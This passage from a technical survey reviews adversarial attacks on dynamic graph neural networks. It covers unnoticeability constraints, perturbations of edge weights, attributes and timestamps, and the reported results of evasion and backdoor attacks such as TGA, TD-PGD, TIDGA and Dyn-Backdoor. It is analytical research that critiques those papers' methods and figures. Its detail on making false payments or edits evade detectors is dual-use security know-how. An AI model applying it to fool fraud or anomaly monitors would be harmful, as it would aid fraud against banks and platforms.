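The constraint gives $\|S_\tau\| \le \varepsilon d_\tau$ for every step after the first, and $\|S_1\| \le \varepsilon_1$. In the sum from $\tau = 2$ to $t$, each set of alterations appears at most twice and $S_1$ appears once. Dividing by the $t-1$ changes gives

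$$\bar d'_t \le (1 + 2\varepsilon)\, \bar d_t + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{t-1}$$

where both averages now run over those $t-1$ changes. The number of edges in the graph has dropped out, and the first-step term shrinks as the sequence gets longer. In the example $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, so the bound is 120 changes per step, close to the 118.5 in the table.

The same argument gives a lower bound of $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, \bar d_t - \varepsilon_1/(t-1)$, without the absolute value. The difference matters when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. Suppose a group of edges is present in every other snapshot and nothing else changes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker may delete the group each time it appears, so the graph never changes. The published theorem rules this out, since $|1 - 2\varepsilon| = 1$ would mean the average can't fall. The experiments varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so the published lower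 bound fails in part of the range they tested.

A plain budget of $\varepsilon$ times the total number of real changes guarantees the same factor of $1 + 2\varepsilon$ for the average over the whole sequence, although Sharma and colleagues argue that a plain budget offers no comparable guarantee. The factor is the same because a monitor can count each alteration at most twice, and this is why the averages in the table are almost equal. The constraint's advantage is that it limits individual steps, with $d'_\tau \le (1+\varepsilon) d_\tau + \varepsilon d_{\tau-1}$ after the first change. This guarantee is more useful because a monitor looking for spikes checks single steps.

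A corollary extends the theorem to the model's node representations, which some detectors monitor instead of the edges. It multiplies the theorem's loose term $\beta_t$ by a constant that depends on how sharply the model responds to its input, so the guarantee is weak for a sensitive model.

The constraint as defined also counts changes across the whole graph, so all 20 alterations at step 3 could involve a single account that normally makes two payments. According to a remark after the theorem, the count could cover only the target's own edges when an attack has one target, which would prevent this.

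### Four rules for event streams

An event stream has no snapshots to compare, so Lee and colleagues wrote a separate set of four unnoticeability constraints for T-SPEAR. *LoReTTA*, which also removes real edges, adopts all four and tightens most of them.

| | T-SPEAR | *LoReTTA* |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | False edges number at most a fraction $p$ of the real ones | The same limit covers insertions and removals together |
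| Plausible timestamps | Times of false edges follow the distribution of real times | The same |
| Recently active nodes | Both endpoints appear in the preceding $W$ interactions | The same, and the two nodes have never interacted before |
| Degrees | At most $N$ false edges per node, where $N$ can vary over time | Each node keeps about the same number of edges as before |

Together, the budget and the timestamp rule limit an attack in roughly the same way as the constraint for snapshots. With $p = 0.1$, an hour with 200 real payments gets about 20 false ones, and an hour with 40 gets about four. A false payment is a single event, so it does not have to disappear later as a false edge in a snapshot sequence does.

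The third rule exists because an edge between long-dormant accounts would stand out. Both papers set $W$ to 1,200 interactions for every dataset, so "recently" covers very different lengths of time. On average, 1,200 edits take about six hours in the Wikipedia data, while 1,200 ratings take about two months in Bitcoin-OTC, a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders that Lee and colleagues also used.

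The fourth rule guards against a sudden jump in one node's activity. T-SPEAR applies the cap $N$ separately to each batch of 600 real interactions, choosing the smallest value that leaves room for all the false edges. This prevents bursts, but a node can still accumulate false edges over many batches. UCI, a record of 59,835 messages between students, has about 100 such batches, so a student who is active throughout could receive dozens of false messages over six months. *LoReTTA* prevents this accumulation by balancing each node's insertions against its removals.

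*LoReTTA*'s constraint limits insertions and removals together to $\Delta$ edges, but its method removes the $\Delta$ highest-scoring edges and then inserts one new edge for each. Taken literally, the method makes $2\Delta$ changes, twice what the constraint allows.

### What the rules miss

All four rules concern counts and times, so an edge can satisfy them and still make no sense. *LoReTTA* acknowledges that its false edges often link semantically distant nodes. On Wikipedia, where most users edit pages in one subject area, a false edge might show an editor of nuclear physics pages editing a page about fashion. T-SPEAR has a similar problem by design, since it chooses pairs that its surrogate model rates as unlikely to interact.

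When edges carry attributes, Lee and colleagues sample a false edge's attributes from their distribution over the preceding $W$ interactions. The sampled attributes resemble those of recent edits in general, but the method doesn't match them to the particular user or page. In a payment network, a false $900 transfer could be typical of the bank's recent transfers but still be very unusual for the account that sends it.

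The timestamp rule has the same weakness, because it matches the activity of the whole network, not of each node. A false payment at noon passes even if the account holder only pays bills at night. The rule also covers only the edges an attacker inserts. Some versions of *LoReTTA* remove edges when node importance shifts most, and none of the four rules prevents the gaps this could leave.

One of the stricter rules might help a defender. *LoReTTA* inserts edges only between nodes that have never interacted, to avoid contradicting the recorded history, so every false edge is a first contact. Its Enron dataset contains 125,235 emails among 184 employees, who form only 16,836 possible pairs, so at least 86% of the real emails must be between people who had already been in contact. A defender could skip those emails and check only first contacts without missing any false edges.

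The budgets are also large, with $p = 0.3$ in the main experiments of both papers. For T-SPEAR on the Wikipedia data, that means adding about 47,000 false edits to 157,000 real ones within a month, so 23% of the altered record is false. A site might well notice 30% more edits, even if their timing looked natural. Lee and colleagues also tested 10% and 20%, but even 10% is nearly 16,000 edits.

To make those edits, the attacker would also need to control thousands of genuine accounts or have write access to the log, because the rules require the false edges to be spread among existing, recently active users. *LoReTTA* presents the absence of new nodes as an advantage, because new accounts attract attention. Dai and colleagues instead let the attacker create fake accounts, which is easier to do and probably easier to detect.

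A budget also counts every change equally. *Strategic High-Impact Assaults* acknowledges this limitation in its own budget, noting that creating a new connection might be easier to detect than deleting a weak one. The difference is larger for a fraudster, because sending a payment costs money, while deleting one from the bank's records requires breaking into the bank's systems.

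## What an attack can change when edges carry attributes

Suppose an attacker wants to change a model's prediction about account B, which received $900 from account A. The attacker can alter the amount, delete the payment, or add a false payment from another account. To add a payment, the attacker must also invent an amount, ideally one that looks normal for those two accounts.

Limits on such an attack need to cover edges and attributes separately. If $A$ is the table of edges and $e_{uv}$ the attribute of the edge between $u$ and $v$, one way to write the permitted set is

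$$\Phi(G) = \Big\{(\hat A, \hat e) : \|\hat A - A\|_0 \le \Delta,\;\; \sum_{(u,v) \in K} d(\hat e_{uv}, e_{uv}) \le \varepsilon,\;\; \hat e_{uv} \in P_{uv} \text{ for new edges}\Big\}$$

The first condition lets the attacker add or delete at most $\Delta$ edges. The second limits how much the attributes of edges in $K$, which exist both before and after the attack, can change in total. The distance $d$ depends on the kind of attribute. A new edge has no original attribute to compare with, so the third condition requires its attribute to come from $P_{uv}$, the set of plausible values between $u$ and $v$. Without this condition, the attacker could add a $1 billion payment using only one unit of the edge budget.

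Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the usual attack on edges, and setting $\Delta = 0$ gives an attack on attributes alone. The budget for an edge attack is generally at most 5% of the edges, according to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022). For static graphs, Sun and colleagues recommend keeping both the number of modified edges and the distance between feature vectors small.

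Alternatively, an attack can have a single budget, with a weight for each kind of change. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) uses four weights, for adding edges, deleting edges, adding node attributes and deleting node attributes. An infinite weight forbids a change, so putting one on edge deletion would model a fraudster who can send payments but can't delete them. Edge attributes would need a fifth weight, and it isn't obvious how large a change in a payment's dollar amount should count as much as one deletion.

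### A prediction that flips with every edge in place

Consider a model that scores a node by the weighted mean of its neighbors' values and predicts a class from the sign of the score. The neighbors' values are +1, −1 and −1, and the edge weights are 5, 2 and 2. The score is

$$\frac{5 - 2 - 2}{5 + 2 + 2} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

If the attacker lowers the first weight to 3.9, the score becomes $-0.1/7.9$, or about −0.01, and the prediction flips. The table compares this with three other attacks.

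| Attack | New score | Edges edited | Total weight change | Largest change to one edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the first weight to 3.9 | −0.01 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Delete the first edge | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Add an edge of weight 1.1 to another node with value −1 | −0.01 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cut the first weight by 0.34 and raise the others by 0.34 | −0.002 | 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

If the budget counts edited edges, reducing the weight and deleting the edge each use one edit. If it sums weight changes, the reduction uses 1.1 and the deletion uses 5. A limit on the largest single change favors the last attack, which spreads small changes over every edge.

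The right measure of an attack's size depends on how a defender would notice the attack. Counting edits makes sense if each edit requires breaking into a separate record. Limiting the change to each edge suits sensor readings, where any error within the normal tolerance would go unnoticed.

A constraint on degrees does not restrict weight changes. Nettack's degree test compares the number of edges per node, which stays the same whether the first weight falls to 3.9 or rises to 5,000. Checking each node's total weight is stricter, but the attacker can evade the check if it covers only the target. Moving 0.6 from the first edge to the second gives weights of 4.4, 2.6 and 2, which still add up to 9, and the score falls to −0.02. To detect this, the defender would have to check the two neighbors, whose totals each change by 0.6.

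### Gradient steps and discrete search

An attacker can use gradient steps when weights are real-valued. In the example, the score's slope with respect to the first weight is $8/81$, so a small cut to that weight lowers the score by about a tenth of the cut. From this slope, the attacker would estimate that a cut of 1.125 brings the score to zero. The cut actually needed is 1, and the attacker can correct the error by recomputing the slope after each small step.

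The slope is less accurate for deletion, which takes the weight from 5 to 0 in one step. It predicts a score of −0.38, but the true score is −1. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) addresses the same problem for binary edges and node attributes with integrated gradients, which average the slope along the path from the old value to the new one. Here the average slope is 0.222, and multiplying it by the weight change of 5 gives the true drop of 1.11. Estimating the average well takes more gradient computations where the model is strongly nonlinear.

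When weights must be whole numbers, such as message counts, the attacker has to round the changed weights at the end. *Optimizing Graph Structure for Targeted Diffusion* (2020) includes this rounding step in its attack on weighted graphs. Rounding can undo an attack that barely succeeds. In the example, 3.9 rounds to 4, which makes the score exactly zero, so the attacker would have to cut the weight to 3.

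For one related problem, changing weights is provably easier than deleting edges. *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who wants a chosen route to become the shortest one between two points. The problem is NP-complete if the attacker cuts edges, so no efficient general method is known, but it can be solved in polynomial time to any fixed precision if the attacker raises weights with a limit on the total increase.

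The method solves a linear program that requires every competing route to be longer than the chosen one. There may be too many routes to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, solves the program, finds the shortest competing route under the new weights and adds it to the program if it is still too short. In most tests, this reduced the necessary budget by 25% to more than 50% compared with a greedy method, but it typically took about ten times as long.

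This guarantee does not hold for GNNs. A route's length is the sum of its edge weights, but a GNN's output is usually nonlinear in the edge weights, so gradient steps can stop at a suboptimal attack.

Signs have only two values, so an attacker can change one only by flipping it. If a table records trust as +1, distrust as −1 and no edge as 0, a budget that sums the sizes of changes counts 2 for turning trust into distrust and 1 for deleting the edge. It therefore treats a reversed opinion as a bigger change than a deleted one, which may or may not match what users would notice. With signed ratings, such a budget can also count a change that keeps the sign as larger than one that reverses it. For example, lowering a rating from +10 to +2 counts as 8, while lowering one from +1 to −1 counts as 2.

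Relation types have no order, and a value halfway between "payment" and "refund" has no meaning. A gradient can suggest which edges to relabel, but the attacker must then test actual labels. With 1,000 edges and 10 relation types, there are 9,000 ways to relabel one edge and about 40 million ways to relabel two.

A vector of edge attributes can mix continuous, integer and categorical values. For example, a record of a network connection might contain its duration, its number of packets and its protocol. The attacker could use gradient steps for the duration, gradient steps followed by rounding for the packets, and a search for the protocol. The distance between two such vectors also depends on the units, since a change of one second becomes a change of 1,000 when duration is recorded in milliseconds.

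### Rules that tie attributes together

Edge attributes often depend on one another, so an attacker who changes one may have to change others to hide it. For example, if A's bank and B's bank both record a $900 payment between A and B, an attacker who alters the amount must make both records show the same new figure. Many programs also store an undirected edge as two entries, one per direction, and an attack that changes only one entry produces a graph that could not occur.

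An attacker who changes payment amounts must also keep each account's totals consistent. In the four-account network, the difference between money received and money paid is −$900 for A, +$100 for B, +$820 for C and −$20 for D. Suppose the bank knows these differences from the accounts' opening and closing balances. If A pays B only $100 after the attack, B's difference becomes −$700. Cutting B's payment to C to zero would restore B's difference to +$100 but reduce C's by $800.

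No other choice of amounts works either, because the attacker can preserve every balance only by changing payments around a closed loop, and this network has none. If C had also paid A $700, the attacker could add the same sum to the payments from A to B, B to C and C to A without changing any balance. In a connected network of $n$ accounts and $m$ payments, the attacker can change the amounts in $m - n + 1$ independent ways. That number is zero for the original network and one with the extra payment. Rules of this kind are linear, so gradient steps still work if the attacker removes the part of each step that would change a balance.

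*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses models of power grids in which the active power entering at a node must equal a nonlinear sum over the lines connected to it. Each line's term multiplies the voltages at its two ends by a factor that depends on the difference between their phase angles and on the line's conductance and susceptance, which describe how it carries current. If an attacker changes only the recorded susceptance of one line, the sum generally stops matching the power. An operator who recomputes the sum could notice the mismatch if it is larger than ordinary measurement error.

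A relation type restricts which nodes an edge can join. "Works for" can link a person to a company but not two companies, and a refund also needs an earlier payment in the other direction. Such rules prevent absurd edits, but they also leave the attacker fewer edits to search. In a graph with 1,000 edges and ten relation types, there are 9,000 ways to relabel one edge, but only 1,000 if just two types fit the nodes of each edge.

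### Formal analyses

Few formal analyses of GNNs cover edge attributes. Tumlin and colleagues describe their method as the first to prove limits on the output of a GINE, a GNN that adds a transformed version of the edge's attributes to the neighbor's state. Setting an edge's attributes to zero is equivalent to deleting the edge in the weighted mean, but not in a GINE, where the neighbor's state still reaches the node.

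The analysis keeps the set of edges fixed and limits the change to each node attribute and each edge attribute separately. The researchers tested models of three standard power grids, with 24, 39 and 118 nodes, to see whether they could prove that the predicted voltages stay within a safe range. Allowing changes of 0.01 in the line data, which they describe as 1%, lowered the share of verified predictions by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the smallest grid, the share fell from 82.7% to 82.5% when node attributes could also change by 0.01. The model probably uses the line data, since the better of two models without that data had about 20 times the prediction error on the 39-node grid.

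This result is less reassuring than it looks because the method, as described, gives each kind of line measurement one coefficient, which shifts that measurement on all lines together. An attacker could raise one line's value and lower another's. In the weighted-mean example, no shift of up to 0.5 makes the score negative if all three weights must rise or fall by the same amount, but separate changes of 0.34 do. The models were also trained on rescaled data, so if the limit applies after rescaling, 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation, not 1% of a line's value.

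Adding the edge attributes increased verification time modestly, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Changes to the edges themselves are harder to handle. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) reports that its computation grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may alter.

For graphs with one weight per edge, *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) bounds how much a GNN's output can change when the edge weights change slightly. The researchers had estimation errors and natural changes over time in mind, but the bound is a worst case, so it also covers small deliberate changes. The bound is very loose. For a network with three layers and 32 features per layer, it multiplies the sensitivity of a single filter, the basic operation in each layer, by 3,072.

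Their distinction between absolute and relative changes is more useful here. An absolute limit might let an attacker change every payment by up to 1% of the largest one. If the largest is $1 million, the attacker can turn a $20 payment into one of $10,020. A relative limit depends on the nearby weights. One of the relative bounds does not grow with the size of the graph, but it holds only if the attacker scales all weights by nearly the same factor. Scaling them all equally would not change the weighted mean, so an attacker has little reason to do it.

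### Timestamps as attributes

A timestamp can serve as another entry in $e_{uv}$. Delaying a payment by seven hours then changes that entry by seven hours, and the limit $\varepsilon$ can cap delays as it caps changes in amounts.

The comparison fails because moving an event also changes the order of events. If the attacker changes the amount of A's 09:00 payment to B, TGN still updates the same memories in the same order, although their contents differ. If the attacker delays the payment until 16:00, B's unaltered payment to C at 15:00 becomes B's first event. TGN processes it with an empty memory for B and a different value for the time since B's previous event.

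The effect of changing a timestamp can also change abruptly. Moving A's payment from 09:00 to 14:59 keeps the order of events, but moving it to 15:01 reverses the order. A gradient can capture the effect of a longer gap between events but not the effect of the reversal, so the attacker also has to search over possible orders.

Delays can create paths, which deletions never do. In the original network, information about D can't reach A. If B's payment moves to Wednesday and A's to Thursday, that information can travel from D to C on Tuesday, to B on Wednesday and to A on Thursday.

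Algorithm researchers have studied how to use delays to contain disease by leaving as few nodes as possible within reach of the infected ones. In *Optimizing Reachability Sets in Temporal Graphs by Delaying*, Deligkas and Potapov (2020) proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of delays is limited but solvable in polynomial time when it is not.

Molter, Renken and Zschoche (2021), in *Temporal Reachability Minimization*, compared delaying edges with deleting them. If A's payment is delayed until 16:00, information about A reaches B but goes no further, while deleting the payment keeps it from B too. A delay therefore can't protect the direct recipient, which narrows the search for the best delays. Their algorithm for delaying takes time proportional to $r! \cdot k$ times the size of the graph, where $k$ is the number of delays and $r$ the number of nodes that may remain reachable.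 It is practical on large graphs only if $r$ is small, since $5!$ is 120 but $10!$ is 3.6 million. They also proved a hardness result that makes a comparable algorithm for deletion unlikely, and *Maximizing Reachability via Shifting of Temporal Paths* (2026) still reports this contrast.

*Optimizing Distances for Multi-Broadcast in Temporal Graphs* (2026) distinguishes delaying an edge, which only moves it later, from shifting it, which can also move it earlier. All of these results concern which nodes information can reach. They don't measure how much a model's prediction would change, because information that reaches a node may still have little effect on the prediction.

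Total delay is a poor measure of how much an attack disrupts a sequence of events. Moving A's payment to 14:59 uses almost six hours of the budget without changing the order, while in a busy log a two-minute delay could move one payment past dozens of others. A better limit would also cap the number of pairs of events involving the same account that change order.

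## Experiments on graphs stored as snapshots

An attacker usually edits past snapshots so that a model mispredicts the next one. Researchers have tested such attacks since 2019, mostly on small email and message networks. The damage they report ranges from a few percent to an almost complete reversal of the predictions. Much of that variation comes from how they ran the tests, especially whether they attacked links one at a time or all together.

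### Hiding one link at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*, tried to hide single links from DDNE, a model that uses a node's links in earlier snapshots to estimate the probability of each possible link in the next. Their white-box evasion attack, TGA, can add or delete up to ten edges, all attached to the same endpoint of the target link.

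TGA computes the gradient of the target link's probability with respect to each possible edge, separately for each snapshot. Within a snapshot, it takes the five edges with the largest gradients, flips each in turn and reruns the model to measure how far the probability falls. This check is useful because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a flip adds or removes a whole edge. The greedy version keeps the single flip from any snapshot that lowers the probability most, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

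An exhaustive version follows every branch of this search. With two snapshots, it could need about two billion gradient computations, compared with 20 for the greedy version, and it performed only slightly better. On emails leaked from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the exhaustive version hid 94% of the 100 links that DDNE predicted most confidently, and the greedy version hid 93%. FGA, which flips the edge with the largest gradient, hid 54%, and random changes hid none.

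The table gives the greedy version's success rate on four email networks, first with any change allowed and then with additions only.

| Network | Nodes | Most confident links, any change | Most confident links, additions only | Best-connected links, any change | Best-connected links, additions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | 151 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DNC | 1,891 | 93% | 88% | 90% | 77% |
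| LKML (Linux developers) | 2,210 | 73% | 76% | 38% | 42% |
| Enron | 2,628 | 83% | 69% | 86% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues describe the loss from allowing only additions as slight, which is fair for most of the table, but on Enron's best-connected links the success rate fell from 86% to 20%. A fraudster who can send payments but can't delete them can only add links. Such an attacker might also open new accounts, as Jiang and Xia (2024) explore in *Adversarial attacks against dynamic graph neural networks via node injection*.

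On LKML, the attack did slightly better when it could only add edges. Having fewer options cannot improve a search that always finds the best changes, so the greedy search must be missing better combinations of changes on this dataset.

The researchers also ran the greedy attack on five monthly snapshots of transactions among 2,866 Ethereum addresses from 2016. It hid 81% of the target transactions, with an average of 5.6 changes. They don't mention limiting this test to additions, and nobody can delete a past transaction from a public blockchain, so a real user would probably do worse.

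### An attack that sees only predictions

*Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that learns by trial and error instead of using gradients. The target model, DyGCN, applies a GCN to each of ten snapshots and passes the results to an LSTM. The attacker can query the trained model for predictions but doesn't know its parameters or design.

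In each swap, the attacker's program deletes an edge between two popular nodes, which have many edges on average, and adds one between two neglected nodes, which have few, so the total number of edges stays the same. If a swap increases the number of wrong predictions, the program receives a reward equal to the fall in the model's F1 score. Otherwise it receives a penalty. The F1 score combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model predicts.

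Calculating the reward requires the true next snapshot, so the attacker has to train the program on past sequences for which that snapshot is already known. The researchers trained the program on five sequences and tested it on five later ones. The F1 scores below are for attacks that changed 2% of the edges in every snapshot.

| Network | No attack | Random swaps | Random swaps among popular and neglected nodes | Learned attack |
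|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggle (274 people with wireless devices) | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.832 |
| Hypertext (113 nodes, conference attendees) | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.465 |
| Trapping (about 1,500 voles) | 0.650 | 0.551 | 0.502 | 0.354 |

The largest fall in F1, 46% on the vole data, is the weakest evidence for the learned attack, because random swaps among the same groups of nodes already lowered F1 by 23%. The vole network has about 4,600 edges over 30 snapshots, so a 2% budget allows about three changes per snapshot. Entirely random changes within that budget lowered F1 by 15%, which shows that the model is fragile even without an attacker. The learned attack's 12% fall on Haggle is better evidence for the method, because random swaps had almost no effect there.

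Fan and colleagues highlight a fall of 37.9% on the vole data when the attacker changes 1% of the edges. That is an average of 1.5 changes per snapshot, but a single swap takes two, so it isn't clear how the attack used this budget.

### A trigger planted in the training data

A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a hidden pattern, called a trigger. *Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) planted a trigger in 5% of the training data, using a short sequence of link patterns, one per snapshot. The backdoored model should predict as usual on clean input, but make the attacker's chosen prediction for one target link whenever the trigger appears. The attacker therefore has to alter the training data before training and the input when the model is in use.

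One network generates candidate triggers, and a link prediction model tests them. The generator's loss is the error between the prediction for the target link and the attacker's choice, plus half the error between the predictions for the whole graph and the graph the attacker wants. The attack then keeps only the links with the largest gradients and rebuilds the trigger at intervals during training. The attacker needs gradients from the training run, which is more access than most poisoning attacks assume.

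The tests covered five models and four datasets. The attack tried to hide 50 existing links and to make the models predict 50 links that did not exist. The abstract reports success rates above 90%. The success rate is the share of time steps at which the prediction flips, counting only steps that a clean model gets right. AUC on clean data barely changed.

But the rate fell below 90% in some tests. On Radoslaw, triggers meant to hide links worked 100% of the time on the model DDNE, 75% on E-LSTM-D and 63% on DynAERNN, even when the attacker had built the trigger with the same model. On the DNC emails, the attack reached 45.5% against the model DynRNN, while a simpler gradient-based trigger reached 97%.

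Triggers also transferred unevenly between models. Those built with DDNE worked 95% of the time on DynAE, which has a similar design, but only 27% of the time on DynAERNN. Chen and colleagues suggest that deeper models spread the trigger's information over more layers.

The triggers were not always small. To hide links, the attack could modify up to 5% as many links as there were nodes in each snapshot, on average. That is about eight links on Radoslaw but about 100 on the DNC data, where the average person has 39 email links over the entire 575 days. Someone who suddenly appears to email 100 people would be conspicuous.

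### TD-PGD step by step

TGA chooses one flip at a time, so an early choice can rule out a better combination later. TD-PGD, the 2023 attack by Sharma and colleagues, adjusts all possible flips together. It is a white-box evasion attack that targets one node or link at a time and can change only edges that touch the target node or either endpoint of the target link. The number of flips in each snapshot is limited to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the real changes since the previous snapshot.

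The attack first relaxes each flip from a yes-or-no choice to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.65 adds a missing edge with weight 0.65, or lowers an existing edge's weight from 1 to 0.35. All values start at 1. Then, 50 times, TD-PGD moves every value in the direction that increases the model's error and projects each snapshot's values back onto the set where every value is between 0 and 1 and their sum does not exceed the limit.

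The projection has a simple form. If clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 leaves their sum within the limit, no more is necessary. If not, the attack subtracts the same number $\mu_t$ from all the unclipped values before clipping:

$$s_t' = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, s_t - \mu_t)\big), \qquad \text{with } \mu_t \text{ chosen so that } \textstyle\sum s_t' = \varepsilon_t$$

It finds $\mu_t$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer. Suppose a snapshot has four possible flips and a limit of two.

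| Stage | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| Clipping alone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Projection with $\mu_t = 0.25$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| Rounding to the two largest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last step rounds the values to real flips. TD-PGD first tries the flips with the largest values in each snapshot, as in the table. It then draws random sets of flips, using each flip's value as the probability of including it. Here flip 1 is always in the set, flip 2 is in it 65% of the time and flip 3 35% of the time. About 23% of the draws contain all three and break the limit, so the attack discards them. Of the valid sets, it keeps the one that causes the largest error.

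Rounding partial edges to whole ones can make the attack less damaging, because a combination of partial edges may have no good equivalent in whole edges. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

TD-PGD computes 50 gradients however many changes the attacker may make, while the greedy attack needs more for every extra flip. On Reddit, TD-PGD took about half as long as the greedy attack. The researchers stopped the greedy search after 300 seconds per target, so its results at large budgets might have been better with more time.

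### What TD-PGD achieved

The link prediction tests used Radoslaw, UCI and Reddit, with three sets of 100 true and 100 false links as targets. The attacked models were EvolveGCN-O, GC-LSTM and DySAT, which uses attention to weigh a node's neighbors and the node's own past representations. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which allows half as many alterations as there are real changes. The last column is approximate because it applies the relative fall to each model's overall AUC.

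| Network | Model | AUC before | Relative fall | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | EvolveGCN-O | 0.74 | 91.6% | 0.06 |
| Radoslaw | GC-LSTM | 0.81 | 52.6% | 0.38 |
| Radoslaw | DySAT | 0.74 | 47.0% | 0.39 |
| UCI | EvolveGCN-O | 0.87 | 96.2% | 0.03 |
| UCI | GC-LSTM | 0.97 | 16.1% | 0.81 |
| UCI | DySAT | 0.95 | 4.0% | 0.91 |
| Reddit | EvolveGCN-O | 0.94 | 79.3% | 0.19 |
| Reddit | GC-LSTM | 0.94 | 15.6% | 0.79 |
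| Reddit | DySAT | 0.95 | 23.2% | 0.73 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC of 0.03 means that the model almost always scores the false links above the true ones. TD-PGD did more damage than the greedy, degree-based and random attacks in every combination except GC-LSTM on Reddit, by a factor of up to four. The greedy attack was often no better than random changes, although it had worked well against DDNE in 2019.

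The choice of model mattered more than the choice of network. Sharma and colleagues attribute EvolveGCN-O's weakness to its simplicity, but they didn't test this explanation.

The node classification tests used DBLP-5, a network of 6,600 authors over ten snapshots, where the model predicts each author's research field. Before the attacks, the three models were 68% or 69% accurate. For the best-connected authors, TD-PGD lowered EvolveGCN-O's accuracy by 30%, compared with 5% for the other attacks, while all the attacks had similarly small effects on DySAT. For random authors, no attack on the edges lowered the accuracy of EvolveGCN-O or DySAT by more than 5%. These authors each had only about ten links over all ten snapshots, so the attacks could change almost nothing within the limit.

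The attack worked much better on those authors when it changed node attributes, which here summarize the words in an author's papers. Accuracy then fell by about 30% for all three models. An attacker gains little from adding false co-author links if a model relies mostly on the words.

In the online version, the attacker has to alter each snapshot as it arrives, without seeing later ones. Sharma and colleagues tested this only on link prediction, comparing it with random and degree-based changes. On UCI with EvolveGCN-O, the online attack was up to five times as damaging as these baselines and close to the offline version. The online attack did poorly against DySAT on Radoslaw and GC-LSTM on Reddit. The researchers suspect that in those cases the model's error at the current step did not predict its final error well.

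### Weighting early snapshots

In 2026 Budi and Amagasa modified this method to favor some snapshots over others. Their attack, TIDGA, replaces the limit on each snapshot with one total budget and multiplies each snapshot's gradient step by a weight. Part of the weight is the position factor $\alpha(t)$, which favors early snapshots. The other part measures how long edges persist:

$$\beta(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|E_t \cap E_{t+k}|}{|E_t \cup E_{t+k}|}$$

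$E_t$ is the set of edges in snapshot $t$, and $K$ is 3. If one snapshot has the edges A–B and B–C and the next has B–C and C–D, they share one of three distinct edges, so the pair contributes 1/3. The idea is that a model learns lasting edges more deeply, so changing a stable snapshot should do more harm. The full weight is $\alpha(t)\beta(t)$, scaled to average 1 over the sequence.

With 50 changes on Radoslaw, TIDGA lowered EvolveGCN-O's AUC by 60.10%, compared with 19.29% for TGA's greedy search and 9.62% for random changes. TIDGA lowered GC-LSTM's AUC by 15.79%, compared with 2.11% for TGA.

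TIDGA's large lead over TGA comes almost entirely from the method it shares with TD-PGD, so the fair test of the weights is to compare TIDGA with TD-PGD. This comparison is in percentage points of relative AUC loss, over budgets of 5 to 50 changes.

| Network | EvolveGCN-O | GC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | TIDGA better by 1.17 to 6.10 | TIDGA worse by 0.34 to 1.38 |
| UCI | About equal | TIDGA worse |
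| Reddit | TIDGA worse by 0.61 to 1.78 | TIDGA worse (3.23% against 6.48% with 50 changes) |

The weights helped in one case out of six, on Radoslaw. The p-value for that case, 0.0000305, is the smallest that a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for 16 pairs. The researchers used four budgets and four random seeds, so TIDGA probably did better in all 16 comparisons. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be noise, although results that share a seed are not fully independent.

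The persistence weight contributed almost nothing. The position weight alone produced a fall of 60.56% on Radoslaw, slightly more than both weights together. The persistence weight alone produced a fall of 54.45%, close to the figure of about 54% for TD-PGD, which uses neither weight.

The planned placement of the changes supports the same conclusion. Budi and Amagasa report that, for Radoslaw, the weights place 65.4% of the emphasis on early snapshots and 7.3% on late ones. The position weight alone gives exactly these shares for the first four and last four of the 12 snapshots that the attacker can alter. It also gives the planned shares for Reddit, 69.4% early and 6.1% late. Either persistence hardly varied between snapshots, or the researchers left it out of this calculation.

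On Reddit, though, 70.2% of the changes were in late snapshots, because the weights only change the size of each gradient step and large gradients can override them. On Radoslaw, about half of the changes were in early snapshots, compared with the third expected from an even spread. These six cases suggest that an attacker who doesn't know in advance which snapshots matter would do better not to weight the gradients.

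### Which results can be compared

TGA, TD-PGD and the attack by Fan and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged, while Dyn-Backdoor changes the training data. A 90% success rate is not equivalent in these two settings, because a poisoning attack has to work after training in which the model also learns from clean data, while an evasion attack can be tuned to fixed parameters. However, Dyn-Backdoor's attacker also inserts the trigger into the input when the model is in use, whereas an ordinary poisoning attacker changes only the training data.

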